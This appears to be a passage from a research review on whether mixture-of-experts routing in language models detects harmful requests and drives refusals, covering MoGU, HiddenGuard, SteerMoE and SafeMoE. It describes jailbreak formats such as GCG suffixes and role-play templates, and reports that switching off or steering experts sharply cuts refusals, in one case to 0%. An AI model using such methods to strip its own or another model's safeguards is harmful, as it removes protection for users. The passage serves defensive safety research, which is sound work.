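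Detection rates have a different weakness, because they depend on a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues typically count a prompt as detected if the probe's score exceeds 0.5. If added text lowers every harmful prompt's score from 0.8 to 0.4 while benign prompts stay at 0.1, the detection rate drops from 100% to 0%, even though the scores still separate the two groups perfectly.

Accuracy also depends on the classifier. At layer 0 of Mistral, the SVM scored 39.1% and the MLP 97.8% on the same hidden states. The SVM's low score doesn't prove that a MoGU router would fail there, although the SVM looks like the closer comparison because the router is linear. Zhou and colleagues used the SVM's default settings, which penalise large coefficients, and early hidden states may be so small that a good linear classifier needs large coefficients. By layer 5, the gap between the classifiers had closed,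 as had most of the gap between models.

Many of the scores are also close to the maximum. Llama 2's SVM accuracy rises from 98.0% at layer 2 to 99.3% at layer 5, a difference of about six prompts if the test set held 450, as the published figures suggest. When most layers score above 98%, the highest score is weak evidence that the model detects harm at that particular layer.

The layer at which the separation appears can also depend on the labels. *HARC* (2026) compares a direction for harmfulness with a direction for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions are most similar around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. A probe trained to detect harmful requests and one trained to detect upcoming refusals might therefore give similar results around layer 12 but could differ considerably in the later layers. MoGU's training requests don't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because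 the target reply to every harmful request is a refusal.

These studies suggest that MoGU V2's later layers are a reasonable place for routers, but a large benign-harmful gap there wouldn't show that the distinction first arises in those layers. Expert selection in Mixtral differed most in the last eight layers, but that comparison used only 20 prompts, so it doesn't settle where the distinction arises either.

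### Where two prompts must have the same weights

The requests for pizza-making and bomb-making tutorials have the same routing weights on every token before "pizza" or "bomb", including any preceding template text. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so this holds in every layer, for both added routers and expert routers.

No defence could detect harm at the opening template tokens, because the harmful part of the prompt hasn't appeared yet. MoGU's local loss doesn't favour any particular weight on these tokens, because half of the 600 training requests are benign. With 400 benign and 200 harmful requests, it would push the glad weight there towards 1, because most of the requests that follow the template would be benign. The weight on these tokens can therefore depend on the mix of benign and harmful requests in the training data.

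### The last prompt token and the first reply tokens

Chat templates usually place fixed tokens after the request, and attention carries information from the request to these tokens. The last one can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of the reply from it. This is why Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues read the last token.

In MoGU, the weights on earlier prompt tokens affect the reply only by changing those tokens' hidden states, and attention in later layers may carry the change to the last token. No attention follows the final layer, so its weights on every prompt token except the last have no effect on the reply. For a 100-token prompt, a plain average counts all 100 of that layer's glad weights equally, even though 99 of them have no effect.

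The first reply tokens matter because the model reads them as it generates the rest of the reply. Zhou and colleagues argue that whether an output is safe depends largely on its first token. MoGU controls the first five reply tokens. The model predicts the first from the last prompt token and the other four from the first four reply tokens, so the router weights at only these five positions act directly on that part of the reply.

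However, the weights on reply tokens may mean something different from those on prompt tokens. In the routers' training, only harmful requests came with refusals, so if the local loss also covers reply tokens, a router could reduce it there by recognising the word "sorry", without any information about the request. On a jailbreak that had already led the model to write "Sure", the same router might then favour the glad responder. A shift on the last prompt token is better evidence that the router has detected something in the request.

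### What averaging hides

Suppose 30 of a prompt's 40 tokens are neutral, with a glad weight of 0.5. The other 10 are informative, with a weight of 0.9 if the request is benign and 0.1 if it is harmful. The benign prompt's average is (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.9) ÷ 40 = 0.6, and the harmful prompt's is 0.4. The averages differ by only 0.2, although the weights on the informative tokens differ by 0.8.

Jailbreaks often add a lot of text. With 390 neutral tokens and the same 10 informative ones at 0.1, the average is 0.49. This average makes it look as if the router has barely responded, although it responds to the informative tokens as strongly as before.

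Averaging can also create differences. Nothing guarantees that neutral tokens have a weight of exactly 0.5, and if theirs is 0.3, length alone shifts the result:

| Prompt | Neutral tokens at 0.3 | Informative tokens | Average glad weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, benign | 30 | 10 at 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Long, benign | 390 | 10 at 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Long, harmful | 390 | 10 at 0.1 | 0.30 |

Length accounts for most of the difference between the first row and the last. It could also skew the published comparison of long jailbreaks with ordinary instructions, in either direction, depending on the weight of the neutral tokens.

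Two studies of hidden states suggest that this loss of information is a practical problem. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over the prompt's tokens diluted a signal concentrated near the end. Nikolenko and colleagues found that a prompt's average uncertainty barely separated harmful from benign prompts, while the trend from its first token to its last separated them much better. On harmful prompts, uncertainty tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma. An average can't capture such a trend because it ignores the order of the tokens.

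With the original MoGU, a 40-token prompt in Llama 2 yields 1,280 pairs of weights. Du and colleagues average these over all layers and token positions in their box plots, which leaves one pair per prompt. The plots therefore don't show how the weights vary by layer and token, although the model computes every pair each time it runs.

A plot of layers against tokens would show it. Each row would be a layer, each column a token, and the colour of each cell the glad weight. For two prompts with the same opening, the plot could instead show the difference between their weights. The invented figures below illustrate this for the pizza and bomb requests, giving the glad weight for pizza minus the glad weight for the bomb:

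| Layer | Opening template | "Write a tutorial on making a" | "pizza" or "bomb" | Last prompt token | First reply token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first two columns of figures must be zero, so they can be used to check the recording. In this example, the early router responds mainly to the word itself, while the late router responds most at the end of the prompt. A real plot might instead show the whole difference on the reply tokens, which would be much weaker evidence that the routers detect harmful requests. Prompts of different lengths would need to be aligned at the end of the request, with the template, request and attack text marked separately. For an expert router, each cell could show the divergence between the two sets of routing probabilities.

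### HiddenGuard's token-level scores

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores harmfulness token by token. Its router is a small transformer that uses the hidden states of a token and its neighbours to give the token a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Despite its name, this router doesn't weight sub-networks. A second component, the activator, scores the text as a whole. HiddenGuard replaces a token with a redaction mark only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so a reply can keep its harmless parts.

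The activator was right at least 99.97% of the time on three models. The router was less accurate at finding the harmful tokens. On the stricter of two tests, its precision (the share of flagged tokens that were harmful) ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, and its recall (the share of harmful tokens that it flagged) ranged from 0.87 to 0.88. F1, which combines the two, was 0.88 on Llama 2 and 0.86 on Llama 3. The F1 of 0.85 printed for Mistral must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which were 0.93 and 0.87 for that model. The correct value would be about 0.90.

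Mei and colleagues also plotted the activator's representations of individual tokens, and those of harmful and benign tokens overlapped heavily. A signal can therefore classify whole texts almost perfectly without showing which parts are harmful. The router's representations formed two clear clusters, but the tokens in that plot came from 200 unlabelled replies to jailbreaks, so the clusters may not correspond to harmful and harmless tokens.

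HiddenGuard's router learned from labels on individual tokens, which GPT-4o initially supplied. MoGU's routers had only one label per request, so their local loss treats "a" in "making a bomb" as being as harmful as "bomb". Attention can also carry information about "bomb" to every later token. Even a full layer-by-token plot of MoGU's weights would therefore show where the routers respond, but not which words made the request harmful.

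## Whether the difference tracks harm or wording, topic and format

A benign-harmful gap shows that a router treats two sets of prompts differently, but the sets usually differ in more than harmfulness. Researchers tend to take harmful requests from one dataset and benign ones from another, and jailbreaks have formats that ordinary requests lack. A permutation test can't distinguish these differences from harm, since a difference in topic would give as low a p-value. A gap is good evidence of a response to harm only if it remains when the two sets match in wording, topic and format.

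### Other explanations of a gap

| Difference between the sets | Example | Possible effect on routing |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Only the harmful prompts contain "steal" or "bomb" | The router sends these words to particular experts in any sentence |
| Topic | Harmful prompts concern chemistry, benign ones cooking | The router favours some experts for chemistry |
| Length | Jailbreaks are much longer | The router favours different experts at later positions |
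| Sentence form | One set has commands, the other questions | The router responds to grammar or to the type of task |
| Unusual text | A jailbreak ends in near-gibberish | The router's scores become more even |
| Jailbreak template | A role-play surrounds the request | The template has its own routing, whatever the request |

Words alone could produce a gap as large as the published ones. Suppose a router picks one expert per token and sends only the words "bomb", "steal" and "weapon" to expert 7. If these words make up 6% of the tokens in the harmful prompts and never occur in the benign ones, expert 7 has a gap of 6 percentage points, which is above Siddiky's 5-point threshold. The router would also send "bomb" to expert 7 in a harmless question about the history of bomb disposal.

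Another possibility for jailbreaks, which Hoffend raises based on hidden states, is that the model may stop processing the text as a harmful request and start processing it as an instruction to follow. This explanation is harder to rule out than the others because this switch could be how the jailbreak works.

### Syntax and token identity in early models

Jiang and colleagues found that routing in Mixtral differed little between topics but followed syntax more regularly. They coloured samples of code, mathematics and English by each token's top-ranked expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and the several tokens of a word such as "Question" often shared one. Routing matched syntax most closely in the first and last layers. It differed slightly for one set of mathematics problems, but Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the set's synthetic text, which covers little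 of ordinary language.

The evidence on syntax is a visual impression from a few samples, but the overlap in experts between neighbouring tokens was also measured. Neighbouring tokens shared a top-ranked expert 14–15% of the time in the first layer and 24–28% at layer 15, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so the router at layer 15 probably also responds to something they have in common, such as their context.

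Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that the router in a model they had trained sent a given token to the same few experts in almost any sentence. One expert tended to receive "can", "will" and "would", and another "have", "has" and "had". An expert that seemed to specialise in code and mathematics tended to receive "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both. These assignments formed very early in training and hardly changed when the researchers cut the share of code in the training text from about 52% to 20%. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral.

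If all expert routers worked this way, a benign-harmful gap would mostly reflect how often certain words occur in each set.

### What later studies found about context

Later studies confirm that token identity matters in the first layers but find that context matters more in the middle ones. Wang and colleagues compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE hadn't been trained for long enough.

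*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) offers another explanation, that the OpenMoE analysis didn't separate the layers. On the overlap measure that Liang and colleagues used, different tokens in code generated from the same opening scored about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 (14 times the random level) at layer 14. But Xue and colleagues looked at other layers and saw no significant differences between them, so insufficient training remains a plausible explanation.

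The decomposition by Ye and colleagues helps explain why the middle layers differ. In six models, token identity, language and position lay mainly in the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing, most clearly in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert at every layer from 8 to 16 in gpt-oss-20b. Many groups had a shared meaning. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

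These groups make it less likely that wording alone explains a gap in the middle layers, but more likely that topic does. If a router handles nutritional substances alike, it may also handle poisons alike, whether the request is about using a poison or treating a victim.

### Word sense, topic and format

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routing depends on the meaning of a word. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in the same sense or in different senses, and asked each model to define the word. Their score corrects for chance:

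score = (shared experts − number expected by chance) ÷ (maximum − number expected by chance).

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If two selections share four experts, their chance-corrected overlap is (4 − 0.25) ÷ (8 − 0.25) = 0.48. Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts, so two random selections share 0.5 experts on average. If two selections share one expert, their corrected overlap is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (2 − 0.5) = 0.33.

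Overlap was lower for different senses in DeepSeek-R1 and in two sizes of Mixtral. The difference was largest in the middle layers and was larger in bigger models. Olson and colleagues point out that this might be due to DeepSeek-R1's greater number of experts rather than its size or training.

A word's sense usually changes with the topic of the sentence, so the test doesn't fully separate sense from topic. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has the same problem in a smaller test. The word "bank" went to mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", with an overlap of 14% to 33% at the three steps measured. The paper concludes that routing is semantic, but this is a single pair, with no comparison pair in which "bank" means a river bank both times.

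*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on topic. The researchers studied six models on nine groups of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. For each group, they identified the neurons inside the experts that contributed most to the output, then the experts with unusually many neurons important only to that group. In Qwen3, these experts received 40% of the selections on new text from the same group, compared with 14% on text from the other groups. In Qwen1.5, the figures were 27% and 23%. A difference in topic between benign and harmful prompts could therefore produce a large gap in expert selection in some models and almost none in others.

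Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also checked whether vocabulary explained the difference between groups by restricting the analysis to the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every text sample. Two samples from the same group still shared far more top neurons than samples from different groups, and the difference remained at 74–91% of its original size. The same tokens therefore made different neurons important in different groups. This result concerns neurons rather than routing weights, although each neuron's score includes the weight of its expert.

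Format mattered too. Samples that matched in both subject and format shared 61–67% of their top neurons. The figure fell to 35% when the subject was the same but one sample used multiple-choice questions and the other used open-ended tasks. Changing a plain question to a role-play could well have a similar effect, but this was not tested.

Not all recent work finds specialisation by topic. Lasy and colleagues report that routing stayed close to proportional across the sources in the Pile, the text collection Jiang and colleagues used. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes late-layer experts in OLMoE as narrow specialists in tasks such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. The results may differ because the studies compared different groups of text. Code, Chinese and multiple-choice questions differ more obviously from one another than philosophy papers do from biology abstracts.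 Benign and harmful prompts that are both short English requests may be more like the philosophy papers and biology abstracts.

### Unusual text and chat templates

Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages to see how routers handle text unlike their training data. The routers gave their top expert a lower softmax probability on the altered text. The near-gibberish that GCG appends to a request could have the same effect. If routers spread jailbreaks over more experts than ordinary requests, that alone is not evidence that they have detected harm.

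The chat template can also hide differences in content. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. Removing the chat template made the routing of unrelated texts less similar. Repeating the texts up to 12 times made their routing more similar, even in models that had routed them quite differently before. A comparison should therefore use the same chat template for every prompt. A small difference in routing in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b doesn't show that the model failed to distinguish the requests.

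### Minimal pairs and harmless questions that sound dangerous

A minimal pair is two requests that share most of their words but differ in intent, such as "How do I open my own car without a key?" and "How do I open a stranger's car without a key?" If the router weights at the tokens after "car" are the same in both requests, the router does not respond to the difference in intent there.

If the weights differ, the result is harder to interpret, because changing any word changes the hidden states. The researcher also needs harmless pairs with equally small edits, such as "my own car" and "my rental car". If the weights track harm, the harmful edits should change them more than the harmless ones do, and in a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues' average divergence of 0.101 between harmful requests and their benign rewrites needs such a baseline, because if harmless edits of the same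 size also gave about 0.1, the figure would reflect only the change in wording.

Hoffend's experiment on hidden states shows how hard it is to match harmful and harmless edits in size. The prompts avoid obvious trigger words, yet in 297 of the 300 sets, the harmful variant was clearly farther from the base prompt than the harmless paraphrase was. Hoffend concludes that the model doesn't rely on keywords. But in one set, the base prompt asks for a loud bang for a theatre production, and the paraphrase changes only a few words, while the harmful variant describes a different device, its effect and a crowded place. This much larger edit could increase the distance whether or not the request was harmful.

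Harmless questions that sound dangerous test more directly whether the router responds to wording. XSTest, a test set by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), has 250 such prompts, including one about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. If a router's weights on the safe prompts match those on the unsafe ones, it is probably responding to words such as "kill". The comparison should leave out shared opening words such as "How do I kill a", where the weights can't differ. If the router treats harmful requests without alarming words as benign, it depends on those words.

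### Held-out topics and control tasks

Another control is to leave one topic out of the training data. A researcher could train an added router on several kinds of harm, but not fraud, then test it on requests for help with fraud and on ordinary questions about money. If it separated benign from harmful requests on the other topics but did no better than chance on these, it would have learned something specific to the training topics. The benign prompts have to cover the same topics as the harmful ones, or the router could succeed just by detecting that a prompt is about finance.

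Expert routers are not trained on harm labels, so the researcher instead picks the experts whose router weights differ most between harmful and benign inputs on some topics, then checks whether their weights also differ on the remaining topics. If they don't, this is evidence against those experts responding to harm in general, though the model might still recognise each kind of harm separately.

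Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. For their control task, they gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

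A control task for harmfulness could give each main verb a random label, for example 1 for "bake" and "steal" and 0 for "paint" and "forge". The researcher would train a new router of the same design on these labels and test it on new requests with the same verbs. If the original router reached 95% accuracy on harm and the new one reached 92% on the random labels, selectivity would be only 3 points, and the original might have succeeded by memorising a list of verbs. If the new router reached only 60%, selectivity would be 35 points, and memorisation would be a much less likely explanation.

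A linear probe on long hidden states may memorise its training labels. With 4,096 adjustable numbers, it can fit almost any labelling of 200 hidden states, even a random one, and the probe behind MoGU V2 was trained on 200 instructions. A probe's accuracy is therefore useful only when measured on new prompts, and even then it can be misleading if those prompts share vocabulary with the training data.

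### Separating content from format

To separate harmfulness from jailbreak format, a researcher can run matched harmful and harmless requests both alone and inside the same jailbreak template. The figures below are invented and show a MoGU router's average unwilling weight on the last prompt token, which keeps prompt length from affecting the averages.

| | Plain | In a jailbreak template | Effect of format |
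|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Harmful request | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Effect of content | +0.40 | +0.20 | |

A study that compared only plain harmless requests with harmful jailbreaks would report a difference of 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The full table shows that, on average, content accounts for 0.30 of this difference and format for 0.25, so almost half of the apparent response to harm is due to the template.

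A router that responds only to harm and one that responds only to format could both produce the weights of 0.20 and 0.75. The first would give 0.20 to harmless requests in the template and 0.75 to plain harmful requests. The second would reverse these two weights. If harmless and harmful requests had the same weight inside the template, the weight would not track harm in jailbreaks.

In the example, the router also distinguishes harmful requests less well inside the template, where the effect of content halves from 0.40 to 0.20. The sigmoid leaves less room for change near 1, but this does not explain the drop. When the weights are converted back to scores with ln(w ÷ (1 − w)), the effect of content still halves, from 1.79 for plain requests to 0.90 in the template.

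The same table works for expert routers, with an expert's selection frequency in place of the weight. To test the effect of content, the researcher would randomly swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within matched pairs and recompute the difference many times. Several templates are better than one, because a single template may contain words that affect the router.

Some jailbreaks suit this design better than others. An instruction to begin the response with "Absolutely! Here's" fits a harmless request as easily as a harmful one, and a researcher can append a GCG suffix to any text. Hoffend suggests a fake system message that tells the model to be extra helpful, followed by a question about baking bread. But a role-play about insurance fraud is itself harmful, so a harmless question inside it would no longer be clearly harmless. The researcher would instead need a role-play of similar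 length and style with an innocent plot.

### Which cells the router studies filled

This table shows which kinds of prompt each of the routing comparisons described so far includes:

| Comparison | Harmless, plain | Harmful, plain | Harmful, jailbreak | Harmless, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGU and MoGU V2 weight plots | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Siddiky | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Marbut and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
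| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *SAFEx* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is empty in all six, though other router studies may have filled it. The MoGU plots are the hardest to interpret because their two groups differ in both content and format. The routers' training included no jailbreaks, so it did not directly teach them to respond to jailbreak templates, but unusual text could still produce a high unwilling weight by accident. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would check this and show whether MoGU refuses them.

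Siddiky and Marbut and colleagues compared benign with harmful prompts and had no jailbreak group, so jailbreak templates probably didn't cause the gaps they found, but differences in words and topics could have. Liang and colleagues kept the harmful request the same and changed its format, so their gaps can't measure a response to harmfulness. The experts they selected may respond to the jailbreak text, or to whatever makes the model answer instead of refusing.

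*SAFEx* comes closest to a full comparison of content and format. Only jailbreaks clearly changed the routing, which suggests that format had a larger effect than content, although the counts also include tokens from the replies. If harmless requests in the same templates changed the routing similarly, the template would be the likely cause.

Zhang and colleagues' rewrites match the wording and topic of the harmful requests most closely. Putting each request and its rewrite into the same set of templates would fill both jailbreak columns and show whether the small difference between request and rewrite remains inside the templates.

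## Whether routing causes the refusal

Even if a model routed benign and harmful inputs differently after researchers matched their wording, topic and format, this would not show that routing causes refusals. The router, the experts and every later layer depend on the same hidden state, so signs of harm in that state could shift the routing and separately lead the model to refuse. To test whether routing affects refusals, researchers have to change the routing and observe the replies.

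These interventions show that changing which experts a model uses can change how often it refuses. They don't show that routing normally determines whether a model refuses, and other experiments suggest that much of the refusal signal is in other parts of the model.

### How weights can differ without changing the answer

Suppose a router gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3 on a benign request, and reverses the two on a harmful one. On both requests, A outputs (2, 1) and B outputs (5, 1), and only the second number affects the chance of a refusal. The layer's output is (2.9, 1) for the benign request and (4.1, 1) for the harmful one. Each expert's weight changes by 0.4 between the requests, but the layer has the same effect on the chance of a refusal. As with MoGU's two responders, an expert's weight alone doesn't measure its contribution. Later layers may also cancel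 or fail to use a difference that an earlier layer produces.

An intervention keeps the prompt the same and changes only the routing, so differences in wording or topic can't explain a change in the reply. The change could still be due to chance, because a model that samples its replies at random may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time without any intervention. Switching off an expert also makes the router use a replacement, and refusals might weaken simply because the replacement makes the model work less well. To rule this out, researchers can switch off the same number of randomly chosen experts that the router uses about as often as the original ones, and check whether ordinary replies get worse.

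### Switching off experts

Siddiky ran Mixtral on 100 harmful prompts with and without five of its 256 layer–expert pairs, then did the same with a second set of five. The router selected one set more often for benign prompts than for harmful ones, and the other set had higher gradient-based importance for benign prompts. In the table, refusals include other replies that give no real help.

| How the five were chosen | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusal became answer | Answer became refusal | p-value |
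|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 24 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Gradient-based importance | 34 | 22 | 15 | 3 | 0.008 |

The p-values come from an exact paired test on the published counts and aren't Siddiky's own. The test uses only the prompts whose reply changed category. If switching off the experts had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 18 heads in 26 tosses is 3.8%, which doubles to 7.6% when equally uneven results in the other direction are included. For at least 15 heads in 18 tosses, the chance is 0.38%, which doubles to 0.75%. By the usual 5% standard, the first result could be chance, but the second is unlikely to be, even after another doubling to allow for the two experiments.

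The unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one experiment and 34 in the other. That difference of 10 is as large as the first effect and nearly as large as the second. Siddiky warns against comparing the two experiments directly because they were separate runs. If random sampling of replies caused the difference, the paired test already accounts for it, because sampling produces changes in both directions. The test doesn't account for a shift in one direction, such as one caused by a stricter standard for labelling one set of replies. Running the unmodified model twice on the same prompts would show how much the counts vary without any intervention.

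Siddiky reports no comparison with randomly chosen experts. The second result is therefore fair evidence that removing those five experts weakened refusals, but not that they have a special role in refusing, since removing any other five might have done the same. Nonsensical replies are unlikely to explain the fall in refusals, because they would count as refusals.

The choice of experts also makes the result hard to interpret. Mixtral's router selected the first set of experts less often on harmful prompts than on benign ones, yet the model refused less without them. If this effect is real, knowing whether the router selects an expert more often on benign or harmful prompts isn't enough to tell whether that expert promotes or prevents refusals. Siddiky doesn't report the matching experiment with experts selected more often on harmful prompts.

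*SAFEx* reports larger effects from switching off small groups of experts in four models:

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| deepseek-moe-16b | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
| Mixtral | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 prompts. With 500 prompts, falls of about 20 points are far too large to be due to chance. The 12 experts in Qwen3 are 0.2% of its 6,144, but they do a larger share of the computation, because *SAFEx* picked them from the experts that the router selected most often.

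Switching off frequently used experts could disrupt many kinds of reply, so a comparison with randomly chosen experts also matters here. *SAFEx* used random experts as a baseline for its probes, but not for the refusal rates. The closest control is an additional test on Qwen3, in which the researchers picked experts without the repeated sampling that normally makes their lists more reliable. Switching off the resulting 15 experts lowered refusals by only 7.0 points. The effect therefore depends on which experts are missing, not only on how many. But one differently chosen group in one model is not a random baseline, and the router may have used this group and the original one at different rates.

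The experts may also matter only for writing the refusal. The list consists of experts that the router often selected on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks, and the counts include reply tokens. Since the models refused most of the plain requests, the list may favour experts that help produce refusal text. Losing them could make refusals harder to write even if the model still recognised the request as harmful.

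*SAFEx* labels a second group of experts as identifying harmful content, but reports only probe results for this group. Probes trained on these experts' outputs classified prompts better than probes trained on the outputs of five randomly chosen experts nearby. This shows that the outputs contain information about harm, but not that the model uses that information when it refuses.

### Favouring experts linked to safe replies

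Interventions in the other direction test whether routing can make a model safer. For their method, SteerMoE, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with labelled answers, and paired two versions of each conversation (*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*). The assistant refuses with a standard sentence in one version and gives the unsafe answer from the collection in the other. Both versions use the same prompt, so its topic and wording can't cause a difference between them.

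For each expert, Fayyaz and colleagues counted how often the router selected it on the tokens of the assistant's reply:

difference = share of tokens in safe replies − share of tokens in unsafe replies.

If an expert is selected for 300 of 1,000 tokens in the safe replies and 180 of 1,000 in the unsafe ones, its difference is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. A positive difference means the expert is selected more often in safe replies. Without changing the experts, the researchers then adjusted the router's scores while the model was running, so that the router favoured the experts with the most positive differences and avoided those with the most negative ones.

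The headline result is that this raised safety by "up to +20%". The unit is percentage points, as the results for individual models show. Each cell below gives the percentage of replies that a separate classifier judged safe, before and after the change:

| Model | StrongREJECT with a jailbreak | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
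| Mixtral | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The gain of 20 points comes from Qwen3 on the jailbreak test. Its share of safe replies almost quadrupled, but the test had only 60 prompts, so the gain is about 12 replies. Most other combinations of model and test had little room for improvement. Mixtral is the better example of a general effect, because it started well below 100% and improved on all four tests.

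Pushing the routing in the opposite direction lowered safety. Without a jailbreak, the largest fall was 41 points, for Mixtral on MaliciousInstruct. On the jailbreak test, the share of safe replies fell from 100% to 0% in gpt-oss-120b and from 93% to 12% in Phi-3.5-MoE. Using the same measure to both raise and lower safety is stronger evidence that routing has a causal effect than a fall alone, since damage to the model would not normally make it safer.

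Some of the experts labelled "safe" may simply specialise in words such as "sorry" and "can't", because the safe replies came from a short list of standard refusals while the unsafe ones were varied answers. But when the "safe" experts were favoured, the models still complied with all 100 harmless requests in a control set that included alarming-sounding verbs, and their replies remained fluent. The effect therefore depends on the request as well as on the experts. The main experiments don't include a comparison with randomly chosen experts, which would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

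An effect of forced routing doesn't establish how the model normally works. Researchers may be able to increase refusals by changing the routing even if differences in routing rarely explain why the unmodified model refuses one request and answers another.

### Keeping routing stable during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune chat models on new tasks, which can weaken the models' refusals. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in routing are part of the reason. Their method, SafeMoE, is unrelated to the SafeMoE that trains experts on unsafe data.

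They measured how far the routing of harmful requests had moved from that of the original model. If the original router gives expert i a probability pᵢ and the fine-tuned router gives it qᵢ, then

drift = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + … + p_N ln(p_N ÷ q_N).

The drift is 0 if the two routers assign the same probabilities. If the probabilities for three experts change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the drift is about 0.085. Kim and colleagues computed the drift on the last token of each harmful request.

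In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2, routing drift and the share of unsafe replies both rose during fine-tuning. Both also rose when the training data was benign, though less than when it contained harmful examples. Kim and colleagues report strong correlations between the two, with very small p-values. These are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate, and successive checkpoints of one model aren't independent observations.

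The better evidence comes from adding a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the model to keep its original routing on 100 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on a summarisation task with some harmful examples mixed in, OLMoE gave unsafe replies to 62% of harmful test requests without the penalty and 5% with it. The original model had given none. The summarisation score barely changed, from 49.3 to 48.9. Five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, gave unsafe replies to 67–84% of the requests after fine-tuning without the penalty and 2–8% with it. With four existing defences that weren't designed for mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE gave unsafe replies to 13–46% of the requests.

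The penalty is a good defence in these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of routing because it can change any part of the model that fine-tuning can change. Router scores depend on hidden states, so fine-tuning can preserve the scores by preserving the hidden states, which also determine what the experts compute. In OLMoE, the penalty covers 64 router probabilities in each of 16 layers, which constrains much of what the model represents about a harmful request. The penalty might preserve refusals mainly by preserving those representations.

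The same problem affects the results by layer. Drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and applying the penalty only to layers 8–15 protected the model about as well as applying it everywhere. But the hidden states in layers 8–15 depend on the earlier layers, so a penalty there can also keep those layers from changing. A more direct test would be to impose the original model's routing on the model fine-tuned without the penalty when it processes harmful requests. If refusals returned, the change in routing would have been an important cause of their loss.

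### The same experts for refusals and compliant answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, tested whether refusing and complying use different experts. They gave each model a harmful request together with a finished reply, once a refusal and once a compliant answer, and recorded the routing while the model processed the reply. Supplying the text in this way is known as teacher forcing. As a comparison, they recorded refusals of two different harmful requests. (These comparison figures are the same as those in *RARE*, which seems to describe the same experiment.)

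| Model | Top experts in common out of 8: refusal and compliance, same request | Top experts in common out of 8: two refusals, different requests | Divergence: refusal and compliance, same request | Divergence: two refusals, different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

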